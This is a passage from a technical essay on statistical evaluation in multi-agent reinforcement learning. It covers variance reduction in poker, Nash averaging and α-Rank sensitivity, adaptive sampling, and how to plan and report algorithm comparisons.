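Kim and Sandholm therefore conclude that the value function must be fixed before anyone sees the evaluation data. They know of no published result that broke this rule, and they say the original Pluribus result was correct. Fitting the function to hands other than the ones it corrects is also safe. For their own estimator, they split the data into ten parts and corrected the results in each part with a function trained on 1,000 hands sampled from the other nine.

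That estimator is meant to reduce the number of hands needed further. Its value function also estimates its own uncertainty in each situation, and hands on which it is less certain get less weight in the average. The main result is a 43% reduction in the number of hands needed, compared with the same estimator using equal weights. The standard error was 75 with the new weights and 99 with equal weights. Simply counting chips had a standard error of 88, which is lower than that of the equal-weight version, so the saving relative to chip counting is about 27%.

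Unequal weights can also bias the average. If the value function is least certain about large pots, and a player earns most of their money in large pots, the weighting will make that player look worse. Kim and Sandholm argue that their statistical model keeps weights and results uncorrelated, and they estimated a bias of only 3 in their main experiment. They make the same argument for two other models, where the estimated bias was 80. The weights moved Pluribus's measured win rate from −80 to about 0 and lowered the standard error only from 83 to 74. That small gain in precision clearly doesn't justify the bias, and the result makes me doubt that the theoretical argument rules out bias in the main model either.

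Across all these methods, the estimates of Pluribus's win rate on the same 10,000 hands range from −98 to +48. The +48 is the original AIVAT result, which used Pluribus's real move probabilities and has by far the smallest standard error, 25. Counting chips gives −70, with a standard error of 88. These two estimates agree within their errors, but one is a win and the other a loss, which is a good reason to name the estimator as well as its value function before the match. The AIVAT result is significant under the one-sided test used in the original analysis, but its two-sided 95% interval runs from −1 to 97 and so includes zero.

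### Payoff models that share data across cells

The methods so far estimate each cell of the payoff table from its own games. Games for different cells often pass through the same situations, but the table doesn't record this overlap. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) replaces the table with a simplified game tree (the extensive form of a game), which records some of the chance events and decisions that lead to each result.

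In their example, player 1 makes a move, a chance event comes out as A or B, and player 2 sees the event and responds. Ten simulations of one pair of strategies pay player 1 an average of 95.9. Event A occurred in six of them, with an average of 97.5, and B in four, with an average of 93.5. In ten simulations of a second pair, where player 1 makes the same move, A occurred five times. The second pair says nothing about the payoffs of the first, but it does help to show how likely A is. Over all 20 simulations the estimate is 11/20, or 0.55, and the payoff estimate for the first pair becomes

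$$0.55 \times 97.5 + 0.45 \times 93.5 = 95.7.$$

The estimate remains unbiased. Konicki and colleagues also derive an error bound for the tree that is $1/\sqrt{c}$ times the table's, where $c$ is the number of strategy pairs whose simulations share the start of a path. With four such pairs, the bound is half the table's, the same reduction as from playing four times as many games.

The example shows why the gain may be smaller in practice. About half of the variance in those ten payoffs comes from the chance event, and the rest comes from variation after A or after B. Using other pairs to estimate the probability of A can therefore save at most about half of the simulations, however many pairs contribute. Larger savings are possible only when strategies partly coincide. If two strategies of player 2 respond to A in the same way, their payoffs after A can be pooled too.

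In experiments on three artificial games, the tree had clearly lower payoff errors than a table built with the same simulation budget. Including more of the chance events lowered the errors further. In the largest game, where each player had 3,652 information sets, the table's error grew as PSRO added strategies, while the tree's settled quickly.

Trained neural networks are harder to fit into this scheme because two networks rarely play identically anywhere. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) let a branch of the tree stand for a whole trained policy, which a player follows from that point on. Adding every new policy at every point could make the tree grow exponentially, so they add each one only at selected points. The researcher chooses how much detail to keep, but pooling assumes that a chance event has the same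 probability in all the games that share a branch. If that probability depends on an earlier move that the tree omits, the pooled estimate will be wrong for some of the strategies, and playing more games will not correct it.

The approach is still uncommon. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, note that researchers usually keep such models as plain tables. For a tournament between finished policies whose games take little computation to replay, a table with enough games in each cell is simpler, and its errors are easier to calculate. A tree is worth building when each simulation takes a lot of computation and many strategies share the same chance events.

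## How payoff errors change a ranking

Some rules for turning a payoff table into a ranking magnify small errors. Suppose policy A truly beats policy B 51% of the time. After 1,000 games, the measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so B comes out ahead about one time in four. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 6,800 games. The mistake hardly matters when ranking by average win rate, because it moves each average by a percentage point or less, but rules that depend on who beats whom can produce a completely different ranking.

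### Nash averaging

Average win rates and Elo ratings depend on which opponents are in the pool. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging to remove part of that dependence. It works as follows:

1. Turn each win rate $p$ into a payoff that is zero for an even match. Balduzzi and colleagues use the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The examples here use the simpler margin, $2p-1$, so a 60% win rate becomes 0.2.
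2. Imagine a game in which two players each pick an agent from the table and receive the payoff of that pairing. Researchers call this a meta-game.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, which gives each agent a probability.
4. If there are several equilibria, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly (the one with maximum entropy).
5. Score each agent by its average payoff against that mixture.

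The fourth step always leaves exactly one mixture. As *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains, any blend of two equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game is also an equilibrium. If two different equilibria tied for the highest entropy, a blend of them would have even higher entropy.

Adding a copy of an agent does not change the equilibrium scores. If a rock-paper-scissors table contains rock twice, paper's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.25 because paper beats both copies. But the equilibrium splits rock's one-third share between the copies, so every equilibrium score stays at 0.

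A small error in the payoff table can change the ranking. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. In a cycle of three, each agent's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.02 between A and B and 0.2 in the other two pairings, so A and B get 48% each and C gets 5%. All three score 0 against this mixture and tie for first place. If 1,000 games wrongly show B beating A 51% of the time, B appears to beat both other agents and gets all the probability. C then falls from a tie for first to last place, 0.2 behind B.

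Balduzzi and colleagues list robustness to small changes in the data among the properties that a good evaluation method should have. The equilibrium is robust in one sense, because if every measured margin is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, no agent in the table can win more than $\varepsilon$ per game on average against the measured equilibrium mixture. In the example, the equilibrium of the wrong table is to always play B, which loses only 0.02 per game to A. Using the wrong table to choose a mixture to play therefore loses little, but using it to judge which agents are good gives a badly wrong answer about C.

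Real payoff tables contain such cycles. In results that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed, an AlphaGo version that used only its value network won 70% of its games against a version that used only its policy network. The policy version won every game against another Go program, Zen, and Zen won 60% against the value version. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. The equilibrium computed from the winning margins puts 62.5% of its weight on the value version, 25% on Zen and 12.5% on the policy version.

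That mixture depends on Zen's 60% win rate, but with as few games as some published AlphaGo results used, the true rate could be just below half. If it were 49%, the value version would beat both of the others, and the equilibrium would give it all the probability. If payoffs are log-odds, a 100% win rate gives an infinite payoff, so the analyst has to cap it, and the choice of cap affects the equilibrium.

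### α-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replaced the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Imagine a population of $m$ players who all use the same agent. Now and then, one of them switches to a different agent, and the others may copy the newcomer, depending on how well it does. If the new agent earns $\Delta$ more than the old one, the probability that it takes over the whole population is

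$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-\alpha m\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if the two earn the same. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. Dividing $\rho$ by the number of possible switches gives the probability that the population moves from one agent to another in a single step. If the process runs for a very long time, the population spends some share of that time with each agent, and α-Rank orders the agents by these shares.

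For games with several players or different roles, α-Rank uses one population per role and ranks combinations of agents. Its computing time grows polynomially with the number of combinations, whereas computing a Nash equilibrium is generally intractable in games that are not zero-sum. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (Koliou and Vouros, 2025), for example, uses α-Rank to order pairings of playing styles in a cooperative graph-colouring game.

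The size of $\alpha$ determines how much a payoff error matters. Take a population of 50 and a payoff difference of 0.02. With $\alpha = 1$, the better agent takes over 3.1% of the time and the worse one 1.2%, so confusing the two changes the ranking only a little. With $\alpha = 100$, the better agent takes over 86% of the time and the worse one practically never. Omidshafiei and colleagues use large values of $\alpha$ because the ranking matches the solution concept that justifies it only when $\alpha$ is large. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the ranking depends only on which payoff is larger, not on the size of the difference.

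The table applies the three rules to the near-cycle above, using an infinite $\alpha$.

| Rule | Who wins between A and B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | A, 51% (true) | 45.5% | 54.5% | 50% |
| Average win rate | B, 51% (measured) | 44.5% | 55.5% | 50% |
| Equilibrium probability | A, 51% (true) | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| Equilibrium probability | B, 51% (measured) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
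| α-Rank share | A, 51% (true) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| α-Rank share | B, 51% (measured) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A payoff estimate with the wrong sign barely changes the average win rate, but adding a few more agents that lose to A would change it. The other two rules are less affected by adding such agents but far more sensitive to a wrong sign.

### How many games the whole ranking needs

Nash averaging and α-Rank both treat the payoff table as exact. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) works out how many games α-Rank needs to be reliable when the table is noisy.

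With an infinite $\alpha$, the ranking is exactly right if every comparison between two payoffs comes out the right way round. Let $\Delta$ now be the smallest gap between two payoffs that a player could get by changing agents while the opponent's agent stays the same. Every comparison is then correct if each measured payoff is within $\Delta/2$ of its true value. Putting that margin into Hoeffding's inequality, for payoffs between $-M$ and $M$, gives the number of games per pairing:

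$$N > \frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S|K}{\delta},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of combinations of agents, $K$ the number of players and $\delta$ the permitted probability of an error anywhere in the table.

With two players and ten agents on each side, there are 100 pairings, and the logarithm in the bound is $\ln 8000 \approx 9.0$ for 95% confidence. If payoffs run from −1 to 1 and the smallest gap is 0.1, the bound requires about 7,200 games per pairing, or 720,000 for the table. The requirement grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a smallest gap of 0.02, which is one percentage point of win rate, requires about 180,000 games per pairing, or 18 million for the table.

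The smallest gap is likely to be very small. Each side has 45 pairs of agents to compare against each of ten opponents, which makes 900 comparisons across the two sides. If the 900 gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest would be around 0.001, and the bound would require about 72 million games per pairing. Rowland and colleagues say the formula has limited practical use because researchers rarely know the gaps in advance.

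In practice, a finite $\alpha$ requires fewer games. In simulations based on a table of ten soccer-playing agents and on a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very small card game, about 1,000 games per combination gave reasonably accurate shares, though larger values of $\alpha$ needed more. This is much less than the bound, partly because the shares only had to be close to their true values and partly because a bound has to cover the worst possible table.

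### Playing the games that could still change the ranking

Adaptive sampling can also target the ranking itself. ResponseGraphUCB, by Rowland and colleagues, starts with a list of all the payoff comparisons that α-Rank needs and keeps a confidence interval around each payoff. It plays games only for comparisons still on the list, and removes a comparison once its two intervals no longer overlap. When the list is empty, it computes the ranking. The intervals are wide enough to keep the chance of any wrong comparison below a limit the researcher sets.

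The number of games needed depends heavily on the type of confidence interval. Intervals designed for win-or-lose results needed fewer games than Hoeffding's. A relaxed version of them needed roughly a tenth as many as the other methods and still made few errors, though it does not have the same guarantee.

Rowland and colleagues also found that requiring more certainty can make the result worse when the number of games is limited. They allowed at most 100,000 games for all 900 comparisons in the soccer table. With a strict error limit, the method used most of those games on a handful of very close pairings and left many easy comparisons unresolved. A looser limit spread the games more widely and produced fewer errors in total. If two payoffs are exactly equal, their intervals may never separate, so in practice the method needs a maximum number of games.

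When the budget runs out, a researcher can still report how uncertain the ranking is. Rowland and colleagues do this by searching the payoff tables within the confidence intervals for those that give each agent its largest and smallest α-Rank share. In the near-cycle above, if only the result between A and B is in doubt, A's and C's shares could each be anywhere from 0% to 33%, and B's from 33% to 100%. These ranges describe the evidence better than a single list with B at the top.

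ResponseGraphUCB is designed to resolve every comparison, including those that cannot affect the ranking. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, give an example with four agents. Two are strong and beat the two weak ones every time. The second strong agent beats the first 55% of the time, so its α-Rank share is 100%. The two weak agents are exactly equal, so they cannot be separated, and the comparison between them does not affect the ranking. In the experiments, ResponseGraphUCB split its games between the strong pair and the weak pair.

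Rashid and colleagues instead choose each game by how much it should reveal about the ranking. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible payoff tables. It draws tables from this distribution and ranks the agents in each, which gives a distribution over possible rankings. For every pairing, it then simulates results, updates the distribution as if they were real, and measures how much the uncertainty about the ranking falls. It plays the pairing with the largest expected reduction. In the four-agent game, it concentrated its games on the two strong agents.

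The saving there was small because the game is so simple. It was clear in a larger game with five weak agents and three strong ones, where each strong agent beat the next in a cycle 55% of the time. Choosing a single pairing in one four-by-four game took 80,000 α-Rank calculations, so the method makes sense only when games are slow to play. Rashid and colleagues give the example of Dota 2, where a game can last two hours. All their tests used small artificial payoff tables, so they don't show how well the method would work with a hundred trained networks.

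### Seventeen algorithms and a million resampled tables

*A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) includes training seeds in the meta-game. It compares 17 methods, of which 14 learn and three follow simple fixed rules, such as never accepting an offer. The methods play a two-player negotiation game in which the players take turns proposing how to divide three kinds of goods. Each player values the whole pool at 10 points but may value the individual goods differently, and both get nothing if they never agree.

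They used ten seeds for each method and played 20,000 games for every pairing of policies. With 170 policies in each seat, that makes about 578 million games. They then repeated the following steps a million times:

1. For each method, draw ten of its seeds with replacement.
2. Treat the method as a player who picks one of those ten policies at random, and average the payoffs accordingly to get a 17-by-17 table.
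3. Find the equilibrium with the highest entropy.
4. Record each method's average payoff against all 17 methods, and its regret, which is how much less it earns against the equilibrium mixture than the mixture itself does.

The spread over the million tables gives an interval for each number. Because the procedure resamples seeds, the intervals apply to the algorithms, not just to the particular agents trained. Noise from the games is small by comparison, since a payoff averaged over 100 pairings of 20,000 games has a standard error of at most 0.004.

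The table shows six of the 17 methods in the version of the game without time pressure. "Search" means that the agent simulates possible continuations before acting. MAPPO is a variant of PPO in which the players share networks.

| Method | Average payoff | Place | Regret | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in training and play | 6.215 ± 0.015 | 1 | 0.010 ± 0.046 | 2 |
| R-NaD with search added in play | 6.158 ± 0.040 | 2 | 0.002 ± 0.020 | 1 |
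| PPO with search added in play | 6.088 ± 0.031 | 3 | 0.480 ± 0.062 | 8 |
| Older search method | 6.074 ± 0.029 | 4 | 0.092 ± 0.023 | 4 |
| MAPPO with search added in play | 6.038 ± 0.027 | 5 | 0.354 ± 0.047 | 5 |
| R-NaD alone | 5.977 ± 0.027 | 6 | 0.045 ± 0.043 | 3 |

PPO with search ranks third by average payoff and eighth by regret. Li and Wellman attribute such differences to success against weak strategies, which raises the average but matters little against strategies a rational player would choose. The exact ranks are uncertain because third and fourth by average payoff are only 0.014 apart, and the methods ranked sixth to eighth by regret have overlapping intervals. But PPO with search has a regret of 0.480, about ten times that of R-NaD alone, and the intervals are too narrow to put that difference in doubt.

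The ranking by regret was also fairly stable here. In a second version of the game, where a deal loses value with every round, the same four methods ranked first to fourth by regret, in the same order. The ranking by average payoff changed, and the method that used search in both training and play fell from first to third. Equilibrium-based rankings can change sharply, but they need not when the methods are well separated and this many games are played.

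The intervals don't account for further tuning. Li and Wellman tuned only the learning rates and fixed each method's other hyperparameters in advance, so an interval describes what would happen if someone repeated the training with new seeds and the same configuration. If more trials had improved PPO, its row would have changed, and the equilibrium might have changed too, which would have altered the regret of every other method. With average payoffs, tuning one method among 17 has a much smaller effect on the others.

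The intervals have two smaller problems. With only ten seeds, a bootstrap interval for an ordinary average is about 18% narrower than the standard small-sample interval. Regret also cannot be negative, yet 0.002 ± 0.020 extends below zero, so figures near zero are best read as "close to the equilibrium" rather than as a ranking. Negotiation is not a zero-sum game, so even its highest-entropy equilibrium may not be unique.

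### Settings as rows of the table

A comparison can include tuning by giving each configuration its own row in the table. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studied whether pricing algorithms for two competing sellers learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Each row of its table combined a type of pretrained policy with a learning rate for adapting during play.

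In a table of ten such strategies, all of which started with optimistic estimates of future profit, one had the highest average score, zero regret and 49% of the equilibrium probability. It had learned to keep prices high with its training partner, and it adapted quickly, with a learning rate of 0.5. Luo and colleagues then built a table of twelve strategies, half of which started with more pessimistic estimates. The same strategy still had a high average score, but two of the pessimistic strategies now shared all the equilibrium probability and it had none. Its regret rose to 0.0102, with an interval of ±0.0018, so noise does not explain the change.

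A larger search budget therefore gives an algorithm more chances to score well in an equilibrium-based ranking, and the added configurations also change which opponents count in everyone else's scores. Adding copies of an existing row has no effect on Nash averaging, but that guarantee doesn't cover new configurations that play differently.

The choice of equilibrium also mattered. In one equilibrium of the ten-strategy table, both sellers always used the fast-learning strategy, and profits were about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In another, which mixed four strategies, profits were about 50% of the way. Readers would therefore expect different amounts of collusion from the same payoffs, depending on which equilibrium a paper reported.

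### A noisy table inside training

Payoff tables also affect training in PSRO, a method that builds a pool of policies one best response at a time. In every round, PSRO uses the table to choose the mixture of opponents that the next policy trains against. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) describes the usual way to fill that table. The algorithm starts with one random policy per player. In each round, it plays a fixed number of games for every pairing that has no entry yet and records the average payoffs.

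The number of games played per payoff entry is a hyperparameter, which OpenSpiel's example script for PSRO sets to 1,000. For a win-or-lose game scored 1 and −1, that gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.06 around each entry. PSRO fills only empty entries, so an error made in an early round stays in the payoff table until training ends.

If the pool contained the three policies of the near-cycle, the 1,000 games would give the wrong winner between A and B about one time in four. The next policy would then train against B alone instead of a nearly even mix of A and B, and it might beat B but lose to A. The mistake is not permanent, because A stays in the pool and can return to the equilibrium once a policy that beats B has joined. But it wastes some or all of one round of training, and training usually takes most of the compute.

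Noise also makes it harder to tell when PSRO has finished. Researchers often stop when a new best response gains almost nothing against the current mixture. If the mixture consists mostly of one policy, a gain of 0.05 measured over 1,000 games is within the noise, so PSRO may be improving slowly or not at all.

More games per entry would help, but the table grows quickly. A pool of 20 policies per player has 400 entries, and adding one more policy on each side requires 41 new ones, or 41,000 games at 1,000 games each. With some of the small training budgets that Rudolph and colleagues tried for PSRO, filling the table can take more games than training. Rashid and colleagues suggest that adaptive sampling suits versions of PSRO that use α-Rank, since most entries in a large pool concern policies that are not part of the solution.

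### Separate rankings for separate contexts

Some near-ties arise because a table averages over different situations. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time on one map and 42% on another. Averaged over both maps, A wins 51%, and a sample of 1,000 games will often show B ahead. But 500 games per map are enough to show with near certainty that A is better on the first and B on the second. Splitting the table by context can therefore replace one doubtful entry with two clear ones, but it leaves more entries to estimate.

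*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) introduces NashEval, which learns a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a driving scenario or a prompt to a language model. NashEval uses existing records of which agents people or other judges preferred. The payoff entry for agents $j$ and $k$ is the probability that judges prefer $j$ minus the probability that they prefer $k$. Each record covers only a few agents, so a model must estimate the missing comparisons, and its errors carry over into the equilibrium.

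The method limits the effect of those errors in two ways. It corrects the estimated payoffs using the probability that each comparison appeared in the records, so small mistakes in the model largely cancel out. It also adds a penalty to the meta-game that discourages putting all the probability on one agent. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique and ensures that it moves by at most the size of the payoff change divided by the strength of the penalty.

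In the near-cycle example, the penalty makes the probabilities much less sensitive to a payoff error. Subtracting 0.1 times the sum of squared probabilities from each player's payoff, which corresponds to a strength of 0.2, gives A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 54% and 16% in the true table. If the payoff between A and B has the wrong sign, they become 27%, 61% and 12%. Without the penalty, the same error lowered A's probability from 48% to 0%. However, the penalized mixture is no longer an exact equilibrium, and B wins 0.027 per game against it in the true game. A strong penalty pushes every ranking toward equal probabilities, so a researcher has to fix its strength before seeing the results, as with any other hyperparameter.

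Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on five reinforcement-learning agents in 256 highway-driving configurations, with preferences from three simulated judges. They measured exploitability as the advantage the judges would give the best opposing choice of agents. NashEval's exploitability was 0.066, compared with 0.105 for an equilibrium that ignores context and 0.099 for the best Bradley-Terry model, which allows for context but not for cycles. Without its correction for missing records, NashEval reached 0.068, a difference within the noise. The gain in the driving test therefore came from allowing for both context and cycles.

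On a second test, with ten language models and 8,742 prompts, NashEval again had the lowest exploitability, but at 0.380 it was still high. A separate score measured how well it identified the winners for each prompt, from 0 when the predicted and true sets had nothing in common to 1 when they matched exactly. NashEval scored 0.30 on the language models, higher than every alternative, but its predicted winners were much less reliable there than on the driving agents, where it scored 0.71.

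## How to plan and report a comparison

The hyperparameter search, the training seeds, the opponents, the exploiters and the number of games can each change a ranking. Reducing the error from any of them takes compute, so a researcher with a fixed amount has to divide it among them.

### A plan for 1,000 training runs

Suppose a researcher wants to compare a new algorithm, A, with two established ones, B and C, on a two-player zero-sum card game too large for computing exploitability exactly. The researcher can use 1,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. At 49 processor hours per run, the average in the study by Rudolph and colleagues, the runs would take about nine weeks on a 32-core machine. Training an exploiter for 10 million steps counts as one run.

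The first item on the reporting checklist in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is the claim the experiment tests. In this comparison, the researcher writes down two claims before training anything: A beats B in direct play, and A is harder to exploit than B.

| Use | How the runs divide | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Code checks, seed noise, opponents, exploiter settings | 60 |
| Search | 3 algorithms × 50 configurations × 3 tuning seeds | 450 |
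| Shortlist | 3 algorithms × 5 configurations × 6 new seeds | 90 |
| Shortlist exploiters | 1 for each of the 90 policies | 90 |
| Final policies | 3 algorithms × 20 fresh seeds | 60 |
| Final exploiters | 2 for each of the 60 policies, each twice as long as a training run | 240 |
| Evaluation games | About 3.6 million games | 10 |

The setup comes first because a bug, such as the textbook's example of a replay buffer that silently overwrites recent experience, can look like a finding. Ten runs are used to check that each implementation reproduces a published result on a small game. Ten more train one configuration of B with different seeds, to measure how much scores vary and whether 20 final seeds are likely to be enough. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an automated research agent for control problems that takes the same precaution before crediting any improvement.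 Another 20 runs train frozen opponents, ten for tuning and ten for the final test. These use a fourth algorithm, because opponents trained with A would resemble those A faces in training. The last 20 runs are used to choose the exploiter's settings by testing it against the tuning opponents.

The search gets the largest share of the budget. Fifty random trials have a 92% chance of including a configuration from the top 5%, and in the small searches by Eimer and colleagues, using more than three tuning seeds generally did not help. Each policy plays 1,000 games against the tuning opponents, and its average payoff is its score. In their guide to experiment design, Patterson and colleagues recommend widening a hyperparameter's range if the best value lies at its edge. The researcher can run 40 configurations per algorithm first and keep the other ten for the widened range.

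The search score measures success against one pool of opponents, so it is a poor measure of exploitability. Training an exploiter against each of the 450 policies would take another 450 runs, so the researcher does it only for a shortlist. For each algorithm, the researcher retrains the five best configurations on six new seeds, trains exploiters against the resulting policies, and keeps the configuration that loses least to them. The new seeds also correct some of the luck in the search, but this gain is modest, and the main reason for the shortlist is to test against exploiters. In the earlier example, where one configuration is truly 0.05 better than 49 others, a shortlist of five with six new seeds raises the chance of picking it from about 11% to about 18%, if both stages use the same score.

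Each final seed requires five runs, one for the policy and four for its two exploiters, so 20 seeds for each of three algorithms require 300 runs. Every final policy of A plays every final policy of B for 500 games, or 200,000 games in all. If win rates vary across policies from different seeds with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the 95% interval for A's win rate against B is about ±5 points, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from variation between seeds. If A's true win rate is 57%, the interval excludes 50% about three times in four. To have 95% confidence that the intervals for all three pairs of algorithms contain the true win rates, the researcher has to widen them to about ±6 points.

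A third of the allowance goes to exploiters because a weak exploiter can reverse a comparison. Each final policy gets two exploiters. One starts from random weights and first plays against early checkpoints of its target. The other starts from a strong network trained by the fourth algorithm. The researcher keeps the one that wins more and measures its winnings again over 10,000 new games, because the better of two noisy results is too high on average. If an exploiter's winnings are still rising when its training ends, the researcher should report this, because the true exploitability is probably well above the measured value.

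The evaluation games need less computation than any other part of the comparison. If a game lasts ten moves, 3.6 million games take 36 million steps, as many as 3.6 training runs, and they require no network updates.

If the game were small enough to compute exploitability exactly, the 330 exploiter runs would be unnecessary. The researcher could choose configurations by exploitability from the start and use the saved compute for more configurations and seeds.

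### The same plan with 100 runs

With a tenth of the allowance, the researcher has to cut every part of the plan. One possible division is 5 runs for setup, 45 for the search, 18 for the shortlist, 15 for final policies, 15 for exploiters and 2 for games.

| | 1,000 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations per algorithm | 50 | 15 |
| Tuning seeds per configuration | 3 | 1 |
| Shortlist | 5 configurations, 6 seeds | 3 configurations, 2 seeds |
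| Fresh seeds per algorithm | 20 | 5 |
| Exploiters per final policy | 2, double length | 1, single length |
| Chance that the search includes a top-5% configuration | 92% | 54% |
| 95% interval for A's win rate against B | ±5 points | ±12 points |
| Chance of seeing a failure that affects 1 run in 20 | 64% | 23% |

The smaller plan cannot support a claim that A is slightly better than B. A would have to win about two games in three for the experiment to detect its lead 80% of the time. The plan also cannot show that B is a weak algorithm, because there is a 46% chance that the search included none of B's best configurations. It can show at most that B did worse with 15 trials.

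If a briefly trained exploiter beats one of A's policies, that policy is exploitable, but a failure is only weak evidence that the policy is hard to exploit. The plan is therefore not enough to rank the algorithms by exploitability.

With few seeds, a confidence interval can also understate the uncertainty in a result. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for training agents under safety limits, measured the width of 95% intervals at different numbers of seeds. The average width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Three seeds were not enough to establish the order of the methods. On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is stable.

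A researcher with 100 runs can learn more by asking a smaller question, for example by dropping C and choosing a game where code can compute exploitability exactly. Then 50 runs can test 25 configurations each of A and B, 10 can go to a shortlist, and 40 can give each method 20 fresh seeds. The chance that a method's 25 configurations include one from the top 5% rises to 72%, and the final comparison has as many seeds as in the large plan. However, the result covers a smaller game and only one rival.

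*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, accepts a single seed for a measurement whose variation the researcher can bound within that run, but not for a claim that one training method beats another. In a game, for example, a researcher could use a single seed to report how often one published policy beats one frozen bot.

### What to report

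The table is a reporting template, filled in for the 1,000-run plan with invented details.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 50 trials each, A beats B in direct play and is harder to exploit |
| Search space | Learning rate 0.00003 to 0.002, entropy coefficient 0.00625 to 0.4, in steps of a factor of 2; all other ranges and fixed values in the appendix |
| Centre of each range | A: pilot runs on this game. B: published settings for a similar game. C: library defaults |
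| Trials per algorithm | 50 random configurations, counting runs that crashed |
| Seeds | Tuning 1–3, shortlist 101–106, test 1001–1020 |
| Selection rule | Five best by payoff against the tuning opponents, then lowest average loss to exploiters; last checkpoint of every run |
| Opponents | Ten used in tuning and ten others used only in the test, all from a fourth algorithm |
| Exploiters | Two per policy, 20 million steps each, same settings for all algorithms |
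| Games per entry | 500 per pair of policies, half in each seat |
| Intervals | 95%, computed over seeds and widened for three comparisons |
| Raw data | Average payoff for each of the 1,200 pairings, the score of every search run, and the frozen policies |

The template should include the centre of each range because a reader can't judge a search without it. Rudolph and colleagues published theirs, so a reader can see that their range of learning rates for NFSP started above the usual values. In the invented example, A's ranges come from pilot runs on the test game. This gives A an advantage over B and C, and the pilot runs belong in A's trial count. The selection rule should cover every choice that depends on results, including the choice of checkpoint. In poker, it should also cover any value function used to reduce variance, which the researcher has to fix before the evaluation.

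With the raw payoff table, readers can drop an opponent, compute an equilibrium or resample the seeds to check whether the ranking depends on how the payoffs are summarized. They can't do this with only the averages for the three algorithms.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper on training language models, warns that a checklist does not replace the actual values. An entry such as "we tuned all baselines" would satisfy a checklist but give the reader almost no information.

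### Where the published guides disagree

For team games, the most detailed guide is *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), by Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues. It recommends ten training runs by default. Patterson and colleagues recommend at least 15 runs of each chosen configuration. Agarwal and colleagues designed their tools for papers with three to ten runs per task, because five runs on each of over 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days of graphics-card time.

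Much of this disagreement comes from the number of tasks. Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each task separately, then summarises all tasks together. In their tests, the intervals were reliable with ten runs on each of 26 games, which give 260 scores, but too narrow with three runs per game. A comparison on one game has no other tasks to draw on, and Agarwal and colleagues say that the bootstrap is less useful there when runs are few. For an ordinary average, a bootstrap interval is about 37% narrower than the standard small-sample interval with five seeds and about 9% narrower with 20. For one game, the minimum of 15 is the better guide and the small-sample interval is safer.

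Patterson and colleagues also advise adding runs if the intervals of two algorithms are wide or overlap. As with evaluation games, repeated checks raise the chance of finding a false difference, so it is better to fix the number of seeds or extra rounds in advance. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is also too strict. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the averages differ by about 3.9 standard errors, but the interval around the difference excludes zero at about 2.8. Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing that interval directly.

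The guides disagree more seriously about which policy to score. Agarwal and colleagues prefer performance at the end of training and consider it not comparable with scores based on a maximum. Gorsane and colleagues recommend scoring the best policy found during training, because people who use these algorithms usually keep the best checkpoint. By default, they train for 2 million steps and play 32 evaluation games every 10,000 steps, which gives 200 evaluations. If every checkpoint had a true win rate of 50%, the best of the 200 would appear to win about 74% of its games. Gorsane and colleagues avoid most of this bias by playing 320 new games with the chosen policy.

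Even on new games, the best-checkpoint and last-checkpoint scores measure different things. A run that learns well and then collapses gets a good score from its best checkpoint and a bad one from its last. Either rule can be fair if it applies to every algorithm, but scores from the two rules do not belong in one table. In a two-player game, choosing the best checkpoint also requires an opponent, which then becomes part of the tuning. The plan above avoids this by scoring the last checkpoint of every run.

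The guides agree about averages more than they first seem to. Gorsane and colleagues adopt the interquartile mean for summaries across tasks, but use the ordinary mean with a 95% interval within each task. The ordinary mean suits a comparison on one game, because an interquartile mean over 20 seeds would discard the five worst policies.

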